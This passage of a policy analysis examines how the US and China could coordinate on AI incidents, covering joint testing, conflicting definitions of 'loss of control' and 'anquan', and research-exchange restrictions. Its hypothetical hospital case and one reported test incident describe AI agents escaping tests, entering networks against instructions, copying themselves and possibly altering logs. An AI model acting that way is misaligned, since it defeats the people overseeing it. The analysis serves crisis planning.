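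Their verdict on verification is less convincing, because they themselves describe how inspectors could learn about a data centre's security and how rivals could plant flaws in the checking tools. They suggest developing the tools in public and rewarding people who find flaws. This would make it harder to plant a flaw, but inspectors would still see inside the data centre.

None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so the paper is also weaker evidence of what Beijing would consider sensitive. Cai, for example, is willing to discuss methods of attacking models, which Western governments might guard more closely.

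### The safest subjects and the most useful ones

The safest subjects for joint work reveal nothing about a country's best models or its networks. Two institutes could test whether a public model gives false or biased answers, improve the statistical methods used in testing, or agree on a template for reports. But an evaluator who has spent five years on biased answers may know little about how an agent escapes from a test. In the hospital case, officials would need to know whether this type of agent can act without instructions, what traces it leaves and whether it can alter a log. Those questions are part of hacking research, where governments have the most to hide.

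Safety and usefulness do not always conflict. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident among the possible protocols. Agreeing on one would reveal almost nothing and could matter a great deal in the first hour of a crisis. The network's hacking tests are another partial exception, since the teams ran downloadable models on public puzzles and looked at whether each agent gave up, wasted effort or made false claims. An American and a Chinese team could practise reading logs together in the same way without disclosing secret techniques or models.

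Such practice would teach each team how the other investigates, but perhaps not what the agent in the hospital is likely to do next. A public model may behave quite differently from the unreleased one that causes the emergency, and the public puzzles only imitate real networks.

### What each form adds to premises 1 and 2

Joint testing helps most with premise 2, which requires shared terms and methods. Two teams that grade the same transcripts learn where their definitions of a safe agent conflict, which a written definition may not show. The evidence comes from friendly countries, and nobody has shown that American and Chinese teams would be as open about why their results differ. The exchange of best practices that Bessent announced would contribute less, because a testing manual does not show how graders apply it.

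There is also some evidence for premise 1, lasting ties between people who will matter in an emergency. Of the 46 people credited in the report on the second exercise, 33 are also credited in the report on the third. But the two exercises were only about five months apart and no later one has been made public, so ties formed over a few months of work in 2025 may already be weakening.

Standards work may produce longer relationships, since delegates can serve on a committee for years, and it gives both countries shared written terms. It reveals less about how the other side investigates a failure, and its delegates probably work less closely with the officials who would handle an incident. Scientist exchange, which puts people in the same building, might create the strongest ties, but even allied institutes do little of it. The UK and Canada have worked together on AI safety since 2024, and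 in October 2026 they were still only "exploring staff exchanges", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

The value of these ties in an incident depends on where the specialists work when it happens. Triolo told VOA that the US–China incident channel would probably need its own technical staff, and that they could be based in existing AI safety institutions. If governments did that, an evaluator who had taken part in joint tests could answer the call. Otherwise, the officials running the channel would have to know about the evaluator before they could consult them.

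## Shared vocabulary in US–China talks on AI safety

An official who takes an incident call may know the caller well and still misunderstand the message, because at least one of them is probably working in translation. Two governments have a shared vocabulary when officials on both sides, given the same list of events, would apply each term to the same ones. They can still disagree about policy. Washington and Beijing could agree on which events count as an agent escaping from a test while one of them refused to report any. They can also agree on a policy before they agree on its terms, as Biden and Xi did at Lima when they endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons without defining control. Premise 2, that routine work creates shared terms and methods, concerns only the vocabulary.

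### Terms that could distort an alert

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers), which English speakers who work on AI often assign to different teams. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), puts both under one heading. Its entry on "safety guardrails" includes defences against data leaks and against prompts written to attack a model, which an American company would probably call security.

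The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Suppose a Chinese AI agent gets into an American hospital's computer systems and Beijing reports an "AI *anquan* incident". A translator in Washington would have to choose between "safety incident", which suggests a malfunction, and "security incident", which suggests an intruder, though Beijing may not have meant to claim either. The problem could be worse for an American message. "This is a safety incident, not a security incident" would be very reassuring in English, but a word-for-word Chinese translation contradicts itself.

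The word *anquan* is also politically sensitive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warns against using "AI security" as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. A Chinese reader who finds *anquan* throughout an American safety proposal might suspect that the proposal is meant to justify such restrictions.

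"Loss of control" is ambiguous even in English. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that some researchers mean a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of its developer's laboratory, while others mean humanity gradually losing its power to AI. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Its own bilingual entry also applies the term to weak management, as when extremists learn how to build a biological weapon from a poorly guarded model, even though the model did what its user asked. A government warned about a rogue agent would search its networks, whereas one warned about extremists would look for people. The English text of the entry also mistakenly reverses the Chinese, describing the danger that arises "without insufficient management".

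In September 2026 the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, as Berkowitz reported. But the Chinese statement referred to the Super Intelligence Dialogue as the China–US AI Dialogue. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but American officials now use it for all AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that Americans had invented SI and that it was already bringing prosperity, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

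An American duty officer who reported an "SI incident" might mean that a coding agent had logged in to the wrong server, but officials in Beijing who read a literal Chinese translation would think the United States had lost track of a machine more intelligent than any human. Washington also describes the channel as one for SI incidents, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident with an ordinary agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent.

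Even writers with time to choose their words can describe the same event in ways that suggest different causes. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Tsinghua's Xiao Qian wrote that an OpenAI agent had reportedly "escaped" into Hugging Face's platform during testing, and that an open-source Chinese model had helped to contain the breach. VOA reported that the agents had "penetrated" the platform. "Escaped" suggests an accident, while "penetrated" suggests a break-in.

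### The nuclear glossary of 2015

The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have tried to fix this kind of problem in nuclear diplomacy. According to *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study for the European Leadership Network, they agreed in 2009 to write a glossary to make their consultations more efficient. China coordinated the work from 2012 and submitted the glossary on behalf of all five in May 2015 (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015*, 2015).

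In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a Chinese–English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The National Academies credit it with leading to the governments' version seven years later. If that is right, it is the clearest known case of unofficial US–Chinese technical work turning into an official text. But an official from one of the five states told Hoell and Persbo that the idea for the governments' version came from treaty negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Both accounts could be partly right, and neither source is disinterested.

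*Anquan* can mean either safety or security. The five states' updated glossary, P5 (2022), separates the two in its Chinese heading by using *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. Russian has the same ambiguity, so the Russian heading adds the adjective "physical" for security. AI specialists could use either method.

Critics complained that the 2015 glossary mostly copied definitions from earlier ones and from the IAEA, and that it lacked terms for disarmament. Officials replied that when five nuclear powers adopt existing definitions, they reaffirm the earlier work. That is a fair answer about technical terms. But Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua, named more basic words that the glossary left out, as The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reported:

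- **Deterrence and compellence.** Americans distinguish using nuclear weapons to keep things as they are from using them to force a change. Li doubts that anyone can tell these apart in practice, since large conflicts grow out of small ones.
- **Arms race.** Americans mean that each side builds weapons in response to the other. Li says that Chinese speakers mean a contest for global dominance.
- **Threat.** On Li's account, Americans see a threat when someone has both the capability and the intent to harm them. Chinese speakers see a "security challenge" in any potentially dangerous situation, whatever anyone intends.

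Li's point about threats matters most for an AI incident. In the hospital case, American officials would stress that nobody had meant to send the agent. If Chinese officials worry mainly about what American agents can do, they could believe this and still be alarmed.

The 2022 edition has three entries under strategic policy, and none of Li's terms is among them. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status. The five held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018, when relations were poor, but the experts began meeting again in Beijing in 2019. As far as is publicly known, no government has relied on the glossary in a crisis.

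### Who is defining AI terms

The longest-running effort is the Track Two dialogue on AI and national security between Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for meetings in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

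The American and Chinese teams write parallel glossaries, in which each side defines a term in its own words and then reads the other's definition. The first Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), mostly covers weapons and military terms. In Munich in February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team has since added one term, in January 2026, probably "loss of control", which the Chinese team had defined three weeks earlier. The two sides have only exchanged definitions, although China Daily reported that Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, described the result as a shared glossary. Exchanging definitions exposes differences that a compromise text might hide, but in a crisis a duty officer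 still wouldn't know which definition the caller was using.

In three other efforts, specialists from many countries have written a single text together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western computer scientists since 2023. Their 2024 Beijing statement lists "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. That red line concerns what a system can do, so a developer could cross it without any incident. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It treats control as the engineering task of monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong. More than 100 experts draft the International AI Safety Report, and a panel with members from about 30 countries comments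 on it.

### Three definitions of loss of control

Tsinghua CISS defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system fails to operate according to the goals humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) requires that humans be unable to direct or oversee the system. The International AI Safety Report is stricter still and also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The table applies each definition to four invented events.

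| Event | Tsinghua | Brookings | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a hospital network against instructions, and its developer shuts it down in ten minutes | Yes | No | No |
| An agent copies itself faster than anyone can delete it, but a planned update will stop it within a week | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent copies itself, and nobody knows how to stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
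| An extremist gets weapons advice from a model that follows the extremist's orders | Yes, as loss of control over knowledge | No | No |

In the first event, an American official could truthfully write that no loss of control had occurred, but a Chinese official using Tsinghua's definition would later conclude that the message was false.

The difference also changes how alarming a warning sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents do something unintended 100 times in a year and their developers can stop them in 95 cases. Tsinghua's definition covers all 100 cases, and Brookings's covers only the other five. If an American reports a loss of control, meaning one of those five, a Chinese official who applies Tsinghua's definition will think there is a 95% chance that the developer can stop the agent. If a Chinese official reports a routine malfunction as a loss of control, Washington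 would probably make the opposite mistake and prepare for an agent that nobody could stop.

Lawyers could add another meaning of "control". Tsinghua CISS suggests adapting two tests from international law, one of which holds that a state controls a group's actions only if it ordered them directly. A lawyer with that test in mind might approve the sentence "the government did not control this agent" as a denial of responsibility, while an engineer could read it to mean that the agent was out of control.

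The word "catastrophic" could also mislead. Brookings defines a catastrophic event as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% of the population is nearly 70 million people. A cyberattack that closed every hospital in a large city would fall far short of this definition, though most people would call it a catastrophe.

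### Whether governments have adopted the terms

No official US–Chinese text appears to have adopted a definition from any of these efforts. Most of the borrowing has been from official texts into the glossaries. The Brookings team took many of its definitions from the Defense Department's dictionary and directives, and the Chinese team built its entry on loss of control around China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. A future joint statement could therefore resemble the glossaries without the scholars having influenced it.

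One phrase from the American glossary, "strategic stability," did become official, but with a different meaning. Brookings defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments used it to describe their relationship as a whole. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they also meant different things by this broader use.

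American and Chinese wording was no closer in November. Bessent said he expected exchanges on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi's phrase in Shenzhen was "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American glossary defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. A general could therefore stay in command of a drone swarm that nobody was controlling from minute to minute.

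Xiao proposes that the official talks adopt the International AI Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Neither government is known to have adopted them. She also thinks the main obstacles are political, because the experts already discuss most of these issues. If she is right, better definitions would do little to get talks started, though they might still matter once an alert arrives.

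### Vague agreements and exact alerts

Diplomats often choose vague words on purpose. Liu calls the result of the Beijing summit a "mutually useful ambiguity" because each government could describe the outcome in its own terms. The two names for the AI dialogue may have been useful in the same way, since Trump and Beijing each kept their preferred term and the talks went ahead. Insisting in September on one definition of loss of control might have delayed the incident channel.

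Alerts need more precise terms than communiqués, which can stay vague for years because nobody has to act on them immediately. An official who receives an alert may have to decide within hours whether to disconnect a hospital or prepare a response. Vague terms also make deception easier. A government hiding a serious breach could write "no loss of control" and later defend the wording. If both governments had agreed on a definition, it would have to lie outright and risk exposure.

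An alert should still let the sender leave the cause open, because a government that had to admit fault in its first message might send nothing. The facts, however, need precise wording. The form below illustrates an American notice about the agent in the Chinese hospital, with invented entries.

| Field | Example entry | What the two sides must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent entered a hospital network | Whether a login is enough, or only damage counts |
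| Who was running the agent | A private company, during a test | Whether "authorised" refers to the company, the government or the hospital |
| Did anyone tell it to enter this network? | No evidence so far | How "no evidence so far" differs from "no" |
| Can the developer stop every copy now? | Two of three copies stopped at 14:10 UTC | What counts as a copy, and as stopped |
| Effects | Patient records read, no equipment affected | Whether reading data counts as harm |
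| Confidence | 80% that nobody directed it there | A common scale, in numbers |
| Request | Keep the logs and do not restart the server | That a request admits no liability |

American specialists already disagree about what would trigger a notice. Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would send a notice as soon as it learned of the unauthorised access under Triolo's trigger, but might wait until the hospital closed under Chan's. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the presidents met that public statements also do not explain what should happen after a notice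 is sent.

The form has no field for "loss of control", "safety" or "superintelligence". Officials can replace each term with a question an engineer can check, such as whether the developer has stopped every copy. They then have far fewer words to agree on than the glossaries contain. Evaluators from the two countries could find the remaining differences in meaning by separately filling in the form for the same ten invented incidents and comparing their answers.

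## Restrictions on US–China scientific exchange

Access is the legal and practical ability of specialists to meet and work together. Evaluators from the two countries need it even to compare answers on an incident form, whether in person or on a call. Practical barriers matter as much as legal ones, since an American evaluator who is legally free to fly to Shanghai may stay home because a university lawyer advises against the trip. Without access, the routine work that creates lasting ties under premise 1 cannot begin. Both governments have restricted access, and most of the measures that directly affect AI date from 2025 and 2026.

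| Country | Measure | Since | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Wolf Amendment | 2011 | NASA-funded work with China's government or Chinese-owned bodies | In force |
| US | China Initiative | 2018 | Nothing directly; prosecutors pursued suspected theft of research and trade secrets | Ended in 2022 |
| US | Narrower Science and Technology Agreement | December 2024 | Leaves universities and AI outside the agreement | Runs for five years |
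| US | Pentagon funding bar | Fiscal year 2026 | Pentagon-funded research with 130 listed institutions, 88 of them in mainland China | In force |
| US | National Science Foundation (NSF) ban | Announced July 2026 | NSF-funded research with bodies on several federal lists | Planned for the fiscal year that began in October |
| US | Fixed end dates for student and exchange visas | Due September 2026 | Length of stay | On hold after a court order |
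| China | Data Security Law | 2021 | Work with data held in China | In force |
| China | Travel approval for AI staff | Reported in May 2026 | Foreign trips by selected people at private AI firms | In force, and wider since September |
| China | Exit rules | September 2026 | Departure of citizens judged a danger to industrial or technological security | In force |

### American rules

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement, a framework for joint research, in January 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments amended and extended it that December (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that some members of Congress had wanted the Biden administration to stop the talks before Trump took office.

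The old U.S.-China science and technology agreement encouraged work between universities as well as governments. The new one covers only government work in the hard sciences and adds an annex on exchanging data, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the think tank CSIS.

The revised US–China science and technology agreement may not cover a joint AI test by two government institutes. The State Department says the agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that one American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what it does cover. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that technological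 collaboration now needs clearance within the US government. An official who favoured joint testing could argue that testing a model is different from developing one, but would first have to win that argument in Washington.

For university researchers, the conditions attached to grants matter more than the agreement. On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to its Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research. The list had long included military academies and universities close to China's defence industry, but these are two of the country's leading civilian universities (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*). Researchers may not use Pentagon money to work with a listed institution or to use its equipment. An American researcher therefore could not use a Pentagon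 grant to work with Fudan's Cai Cuihong on her suggestion that the two countries exchange methods for evaluating AI models, though the two could still discuss it privately.

In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. By October the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). Virginia Tech, for example, brought forward the end of a joint degree programme with Xidian University from 2029. Universities also cut some ties with institutions not on the list as a precaution, according to the Pentagon statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*.

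The NSF used to judge projects with flagged Chinese institutions case by case, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). Its letter of 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that it would not fund research with organisations on any of several federal lists, or with their employees. The ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a press report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. In September the University of Kentucky still described the policy as forthcoming. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill that John Moolenaar introduced in the House of Representatives in May, would apply a similar ban to all federal research funding.

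In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which limits exports of American technology, according to the Federal Register (2025). The academy replied that its research was publicly accessible and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety, as Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. The listing does not forbid anyone to talk to the academy, but American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An American evaluator would therefore have to know which unpublished methods the rules cover before describing any at a meeting.

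Visa policy is less settled. CSIS reports that in 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. A separate rule would replace open-ended stays for students and exchange visitors with fixed end dates, but a federal court put it on hold the day before it was to take effect, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Postpones Changes to F and J Admission Dates* (2026).

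### Chinese rules

Unlike US restrictions, which mostly concern money, China's mostly limit travel. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that relied on unnamed sources. Beijing had long restricted travel by prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists, but extending the restrictions to private companies was unusual. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg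 report in The Business Times.

General exit rules that took effect the same month let the government stop citizens who break technology import or export regulations from leaving the country. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how widely Beijing applies the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Even if approval turns out to be routine, an engineer who asks to attend an AI safety meeting abroad draws official attention and may decide that the meeting is not worth it.

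Researchers who meet by video avoid the travel rules, but the rules on sharing information still apply. According to CSIS, working with data in China has become harder since the Data Security Law of 2021. A revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A Chinese institute might have to check both laws before sending an American partner the transcripts of a hacking test.

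Americans who travel to China also worry about being detained. Under the renewed Science and Technology Agreement, neither side "should" arbitrarily detain the other's scientists or stop them from leaving. That wording is weak, and the clause protects only people doing work under the agreement, so it would not help a private AI researcher. In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained an American political analyst, Min Zin, whom they suspect of breaking Chinese law. He was not there for a science project, but his detention may still make university lawyers wary of research travel to China.

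### Fewer students and fewer joint papers

Most of the available figures cover science or education in general. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29%, from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25. Americans studying in China fell from some 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, most of them on short undergraduate programmes. The imbalance matters for an incident call because many Chinese evaluators will have studied in America and know how its institutions work, but few of their American counterparts will know Chinese institutions as well.

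Chen also attributes a "massive outflow" of US-trained Chinese scientists partly to the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against the theft of trade secrets, but gives no number. According to CSIS, the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors has dropped since 2018, when the campaign began, while China's collaboration with the European Union has kept growing. The pandemic probably does not explain the whole American decline, because it disrupted travel to Europe too. The campaign may not fully explain it either, because relations between the two governments were worsening at the same time.

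China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although Americans wrote most of their papers without a foreign co-author. The comparison leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show the effects of the latest restrictions. There is no public count of cancelled visits or refused visas among AI safety specialists.

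Participants' accounts suggest that private talks continue, even though American officials now take less interest in them. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she had joined several Track Two discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found them "very substantive", KPBS reported. Holding the meetings in China spares the Chinese participants from needing permission to leave the country. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from Chinese state media, also lists unofficial talks on AI safety governance and a student exchange on AI between Yale and Renmin universities.

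These contacts are mostly conversations, while Premise 1 depends on repeated technical work, which American funding rules restrict. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel among the results of the September summit, but nothing that eases the restrictions on scientists.

### The case for restrictions

American officials fear that Chinese institutions will use joint research to acquire technology for the Chinese state. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that every listed institution had shown "problematic behavior" and that his department had in many cases documented the diversion of American research funding (The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*). The Pentagon did not publish its evidence against individual institutions,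 so outsiders cannot check these claims. China's Commerce Ministry says Washington has overstretched the idea of national security (China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs*, 2026). But the fear is reasonable in principle, and espionage had already ended the exchange between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories.

A newer dispute is over distillation, the training of one AI model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. Each country has accused the other of stealing AI capabilities. A company can distil a model through ordinary user accounts without meeting anyone who built it, so restricting university exchanges does little to stop distillation.

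Joint testing could help a competitor learn from American models. The international network's hacking tests allowed each model up to about 3 billion tokens over all its attempts. Those models were public, so the transcripts revealed little. Transcripts of the same length from an unreleased American model would show a competitor how the model solves long problems step by step.

CSIS also argues for contact on security grounds, saying that working with Chinese scientists gives the United States a better idea of what is happening inside China's scientific establishment. That is true, but it may not reassure Chinese security officials, who would have the same reason to see an American evaluator as a collector of information.

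### Could governments exempt safety work?

Supporters of contact can reply that governments should exempt AI safety from these rules, and can cite a precedent from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

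AI safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. It can make a model safer, but it also makes the model more useful, so exempting all safety research from restrictions would also exempt some work that helps a competitor.

Governments could limit scientific exchange in at least three ways. They could bar particular institutions, as the American funding rules do. They could allow particular subjects, such as anything classed as AI safety. Or they could allow only certain material: public models, public test questions, and methods that both sides are willing to publish. The table applies each rule on its own to four invented projects.

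| Project | By institution | By subject | By material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a template for incident reports with a scholar at Fudan | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reading an open model's logs with a listed laboratory | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with an unlisted institute | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Sharing unpublished training methods with an unlisted university | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

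The rule based on institutions gets all four projects wrong, since the first two would reveal little and the last two could reveal a great deal. Real listed institutions may pose risks that these examples leave out, such as a visitor looking around the rest of the laboratory. Governments could reduce that risk by moving the work online or to a neutral site. The rule based on material gives the best results, but it excludes the unreleased models that may be most likely to cause an emergency.

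Any exemption would have to be explicit, because universities avoid activities that the rules might prohibit. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the NSF has not defined "collaboration", which could include joint papers, visiting scholars or shared data. A university that recklessly signs a false certificate could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. To use invented figures, if a joint paper is worth $100,000 to a university and an investigation would cost it $20 million, the university does better to refuse the paper when the chance of an investigation is above one in 200.

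Interpretations of a restriction can also become stricter. The Wolf Amendment did not previously apply to Chinese nationals who were not representing their government. NASA has since warned some grant holders that they may be in breach, and Northwestern University now advises researchers that the ban covers people with connections to Chinese institutions, according to R&D World. An AI exemption could likewise be interpreted more narrowly unless it named the permitted activities.

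Beijing would have to act too, perhaps by giving a small group of evaluators standing approval to travel and to send agreed test results abroad. If Washington alone granted an exemption, American evaluators' Chinese partners might still be unable to attend. Government institutes might avoid some of these problems, since the official exchange on testing that Bessent described would not need an NSF grant. Someone in each government would still have to approve what the evaluators may say.

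The wording would also have to match in both languages. The English text of the 2024 agreement makes joint work subject to each country's laws and "regulations", but the Chinese text uses a term for lower-ranking rules. China IPR warns that this could let a minor Chinese decree undo the agreement's terms on who owns joint inventions.

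## Choosing people and formats for contacts on AI safety

Even if both governments let evaluators travel and exchange test results, somebody would still have to decide whom to invite, how often to meet and whether to write anything down. Most of these choices involve trade-offs.

### Who attends

University researchers can judge a technical claim, and they lose little by admitting that they don't know something. But they seldom have an AI agent's logs, and few ministers know them. Engineers at AI companies do have the logs. In October 2025, members of a digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on US–China Relations recommended high-level talks between "leading labs and AI safety experts" on loss of control, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026). Company engineers also have to think about lawyers, customers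 and any competitors at the table, though.

Officials at AI safety institutes can read logs and reach a minister, but they arrive with instructions. Former officials know which office decides what, but this knowledge goes out of date when a new president brings in new staff. Military officers would help leaders judge whether an intrusion was an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests that retired officers discuss crisis decision-making with scholars and think tanks. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving officers, who are closer to the decision. Including serving officers could also lead a government to cancel the meeting during a military dispute, as China cancelled several dialogues in 2022.

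Sending people close to decision-makers also carries a risk, because they know more that the other side would like to learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has as good a reason to send people who know very little as Americans have to attend.

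People get to know one another faster in small groups. With six people a side, everyone can spend 20 minutes alone with each foreign counterpart in two hours. With 20 a side, that takes nearly seven hours. But a larger group includes more kinds of expertise and leaves more people to call when somebody is on holiday.

### Approval, venue and record

Governments can approve a contact or merely tolerate it. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has taken part in the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua for seven years. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says that unofficial experts can explore ideas safely because governments keep "total deniability". He adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. In an emergency, however, an expert whose contact is only tolerated has no permission to pass anything on. An expert whose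 contact is approved may have permission, but the other side will take every remark as official. As a compromise, governments could approve the participants and an emergency procedure, but not the participants' opinions.

The choice of host country affects who can come. NCUSCR alternates between China and the United States, and held its last three rounds in Suzhou, Washington and Beijing. This gives each side some experience of the other's institutions, but one delegation always needs visas. A neutral host looks more even-handed, although Chinese AI staff may still need permission to travel. Singapore is now one such host. The *Singapore Consensus* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists contributors from Fudan University, the Chinese company Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute, and describes a scientific exchange that Singapore held that May.

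A written record helps newcomers but can make people cautious. Samm Sacks told NPR that Track Two participants speak more candidly because they need not reach a consensus "that would become public", KPBS reported. NCUSCR partly avoids the problem by keeping the discussion off the record and then publishing a joint text with the delegates' names. Both sides have to agree on the wording, which takes time. The text from the December 2023 round is dated April 2024 (NCUSCR, 2024), and the one from the October 2024 round is dated March 2025 (NCUSCR, 2025). Organisers can avoid the negotiation by writing their own summary, as Thornton and Sparkman (2026) did for another annual dialogue, run by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), but such a summary does not bind the Chinese participants.

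### Frequency and replacement

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met about every six months since 2019, while NCUSCR's digital economy group meets roughly once a year. Frequent meetings cost more, and busy people may send deputies, but a group that meets less often ends up discussing models that developers have already replaced.

Brookings (2025) stresses that its dialogue kept consistent teams through two American administrations. Stable teams build trust, but people also retire and change jobs. Suppose each side has ten members, each with a 15% chance of leaving a useful post in any year. After five years, about 44% of them would still be in place, and both members would remain in only about 20 of the 100 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese member.

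Organisers could ask each departing member to bring a successor to two meetings before leaving. They could also attach a seat to an office, such as the head of testing at an institute, so that it never falls vacant, though the other members may not know the new occupant. Replacements could also come from NCAFP's separate group for younger specialists, whose essays appear in its *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), but its members may take years to reach influential jobs. NCUSCR's participants asked for contact points that "survive political transitions", but these are hard to arrange.

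### Four existing formats

| Format | Who takes part | What it produces | Most plausible use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCUSCR digital economy dialogue | Former officials, scholars and people from industry | A joint text for both governments | Telling officials which office to call |
| Economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | American and Chinese policy experts | Knowledge of each side's red lines | Predicting how the other government will react |
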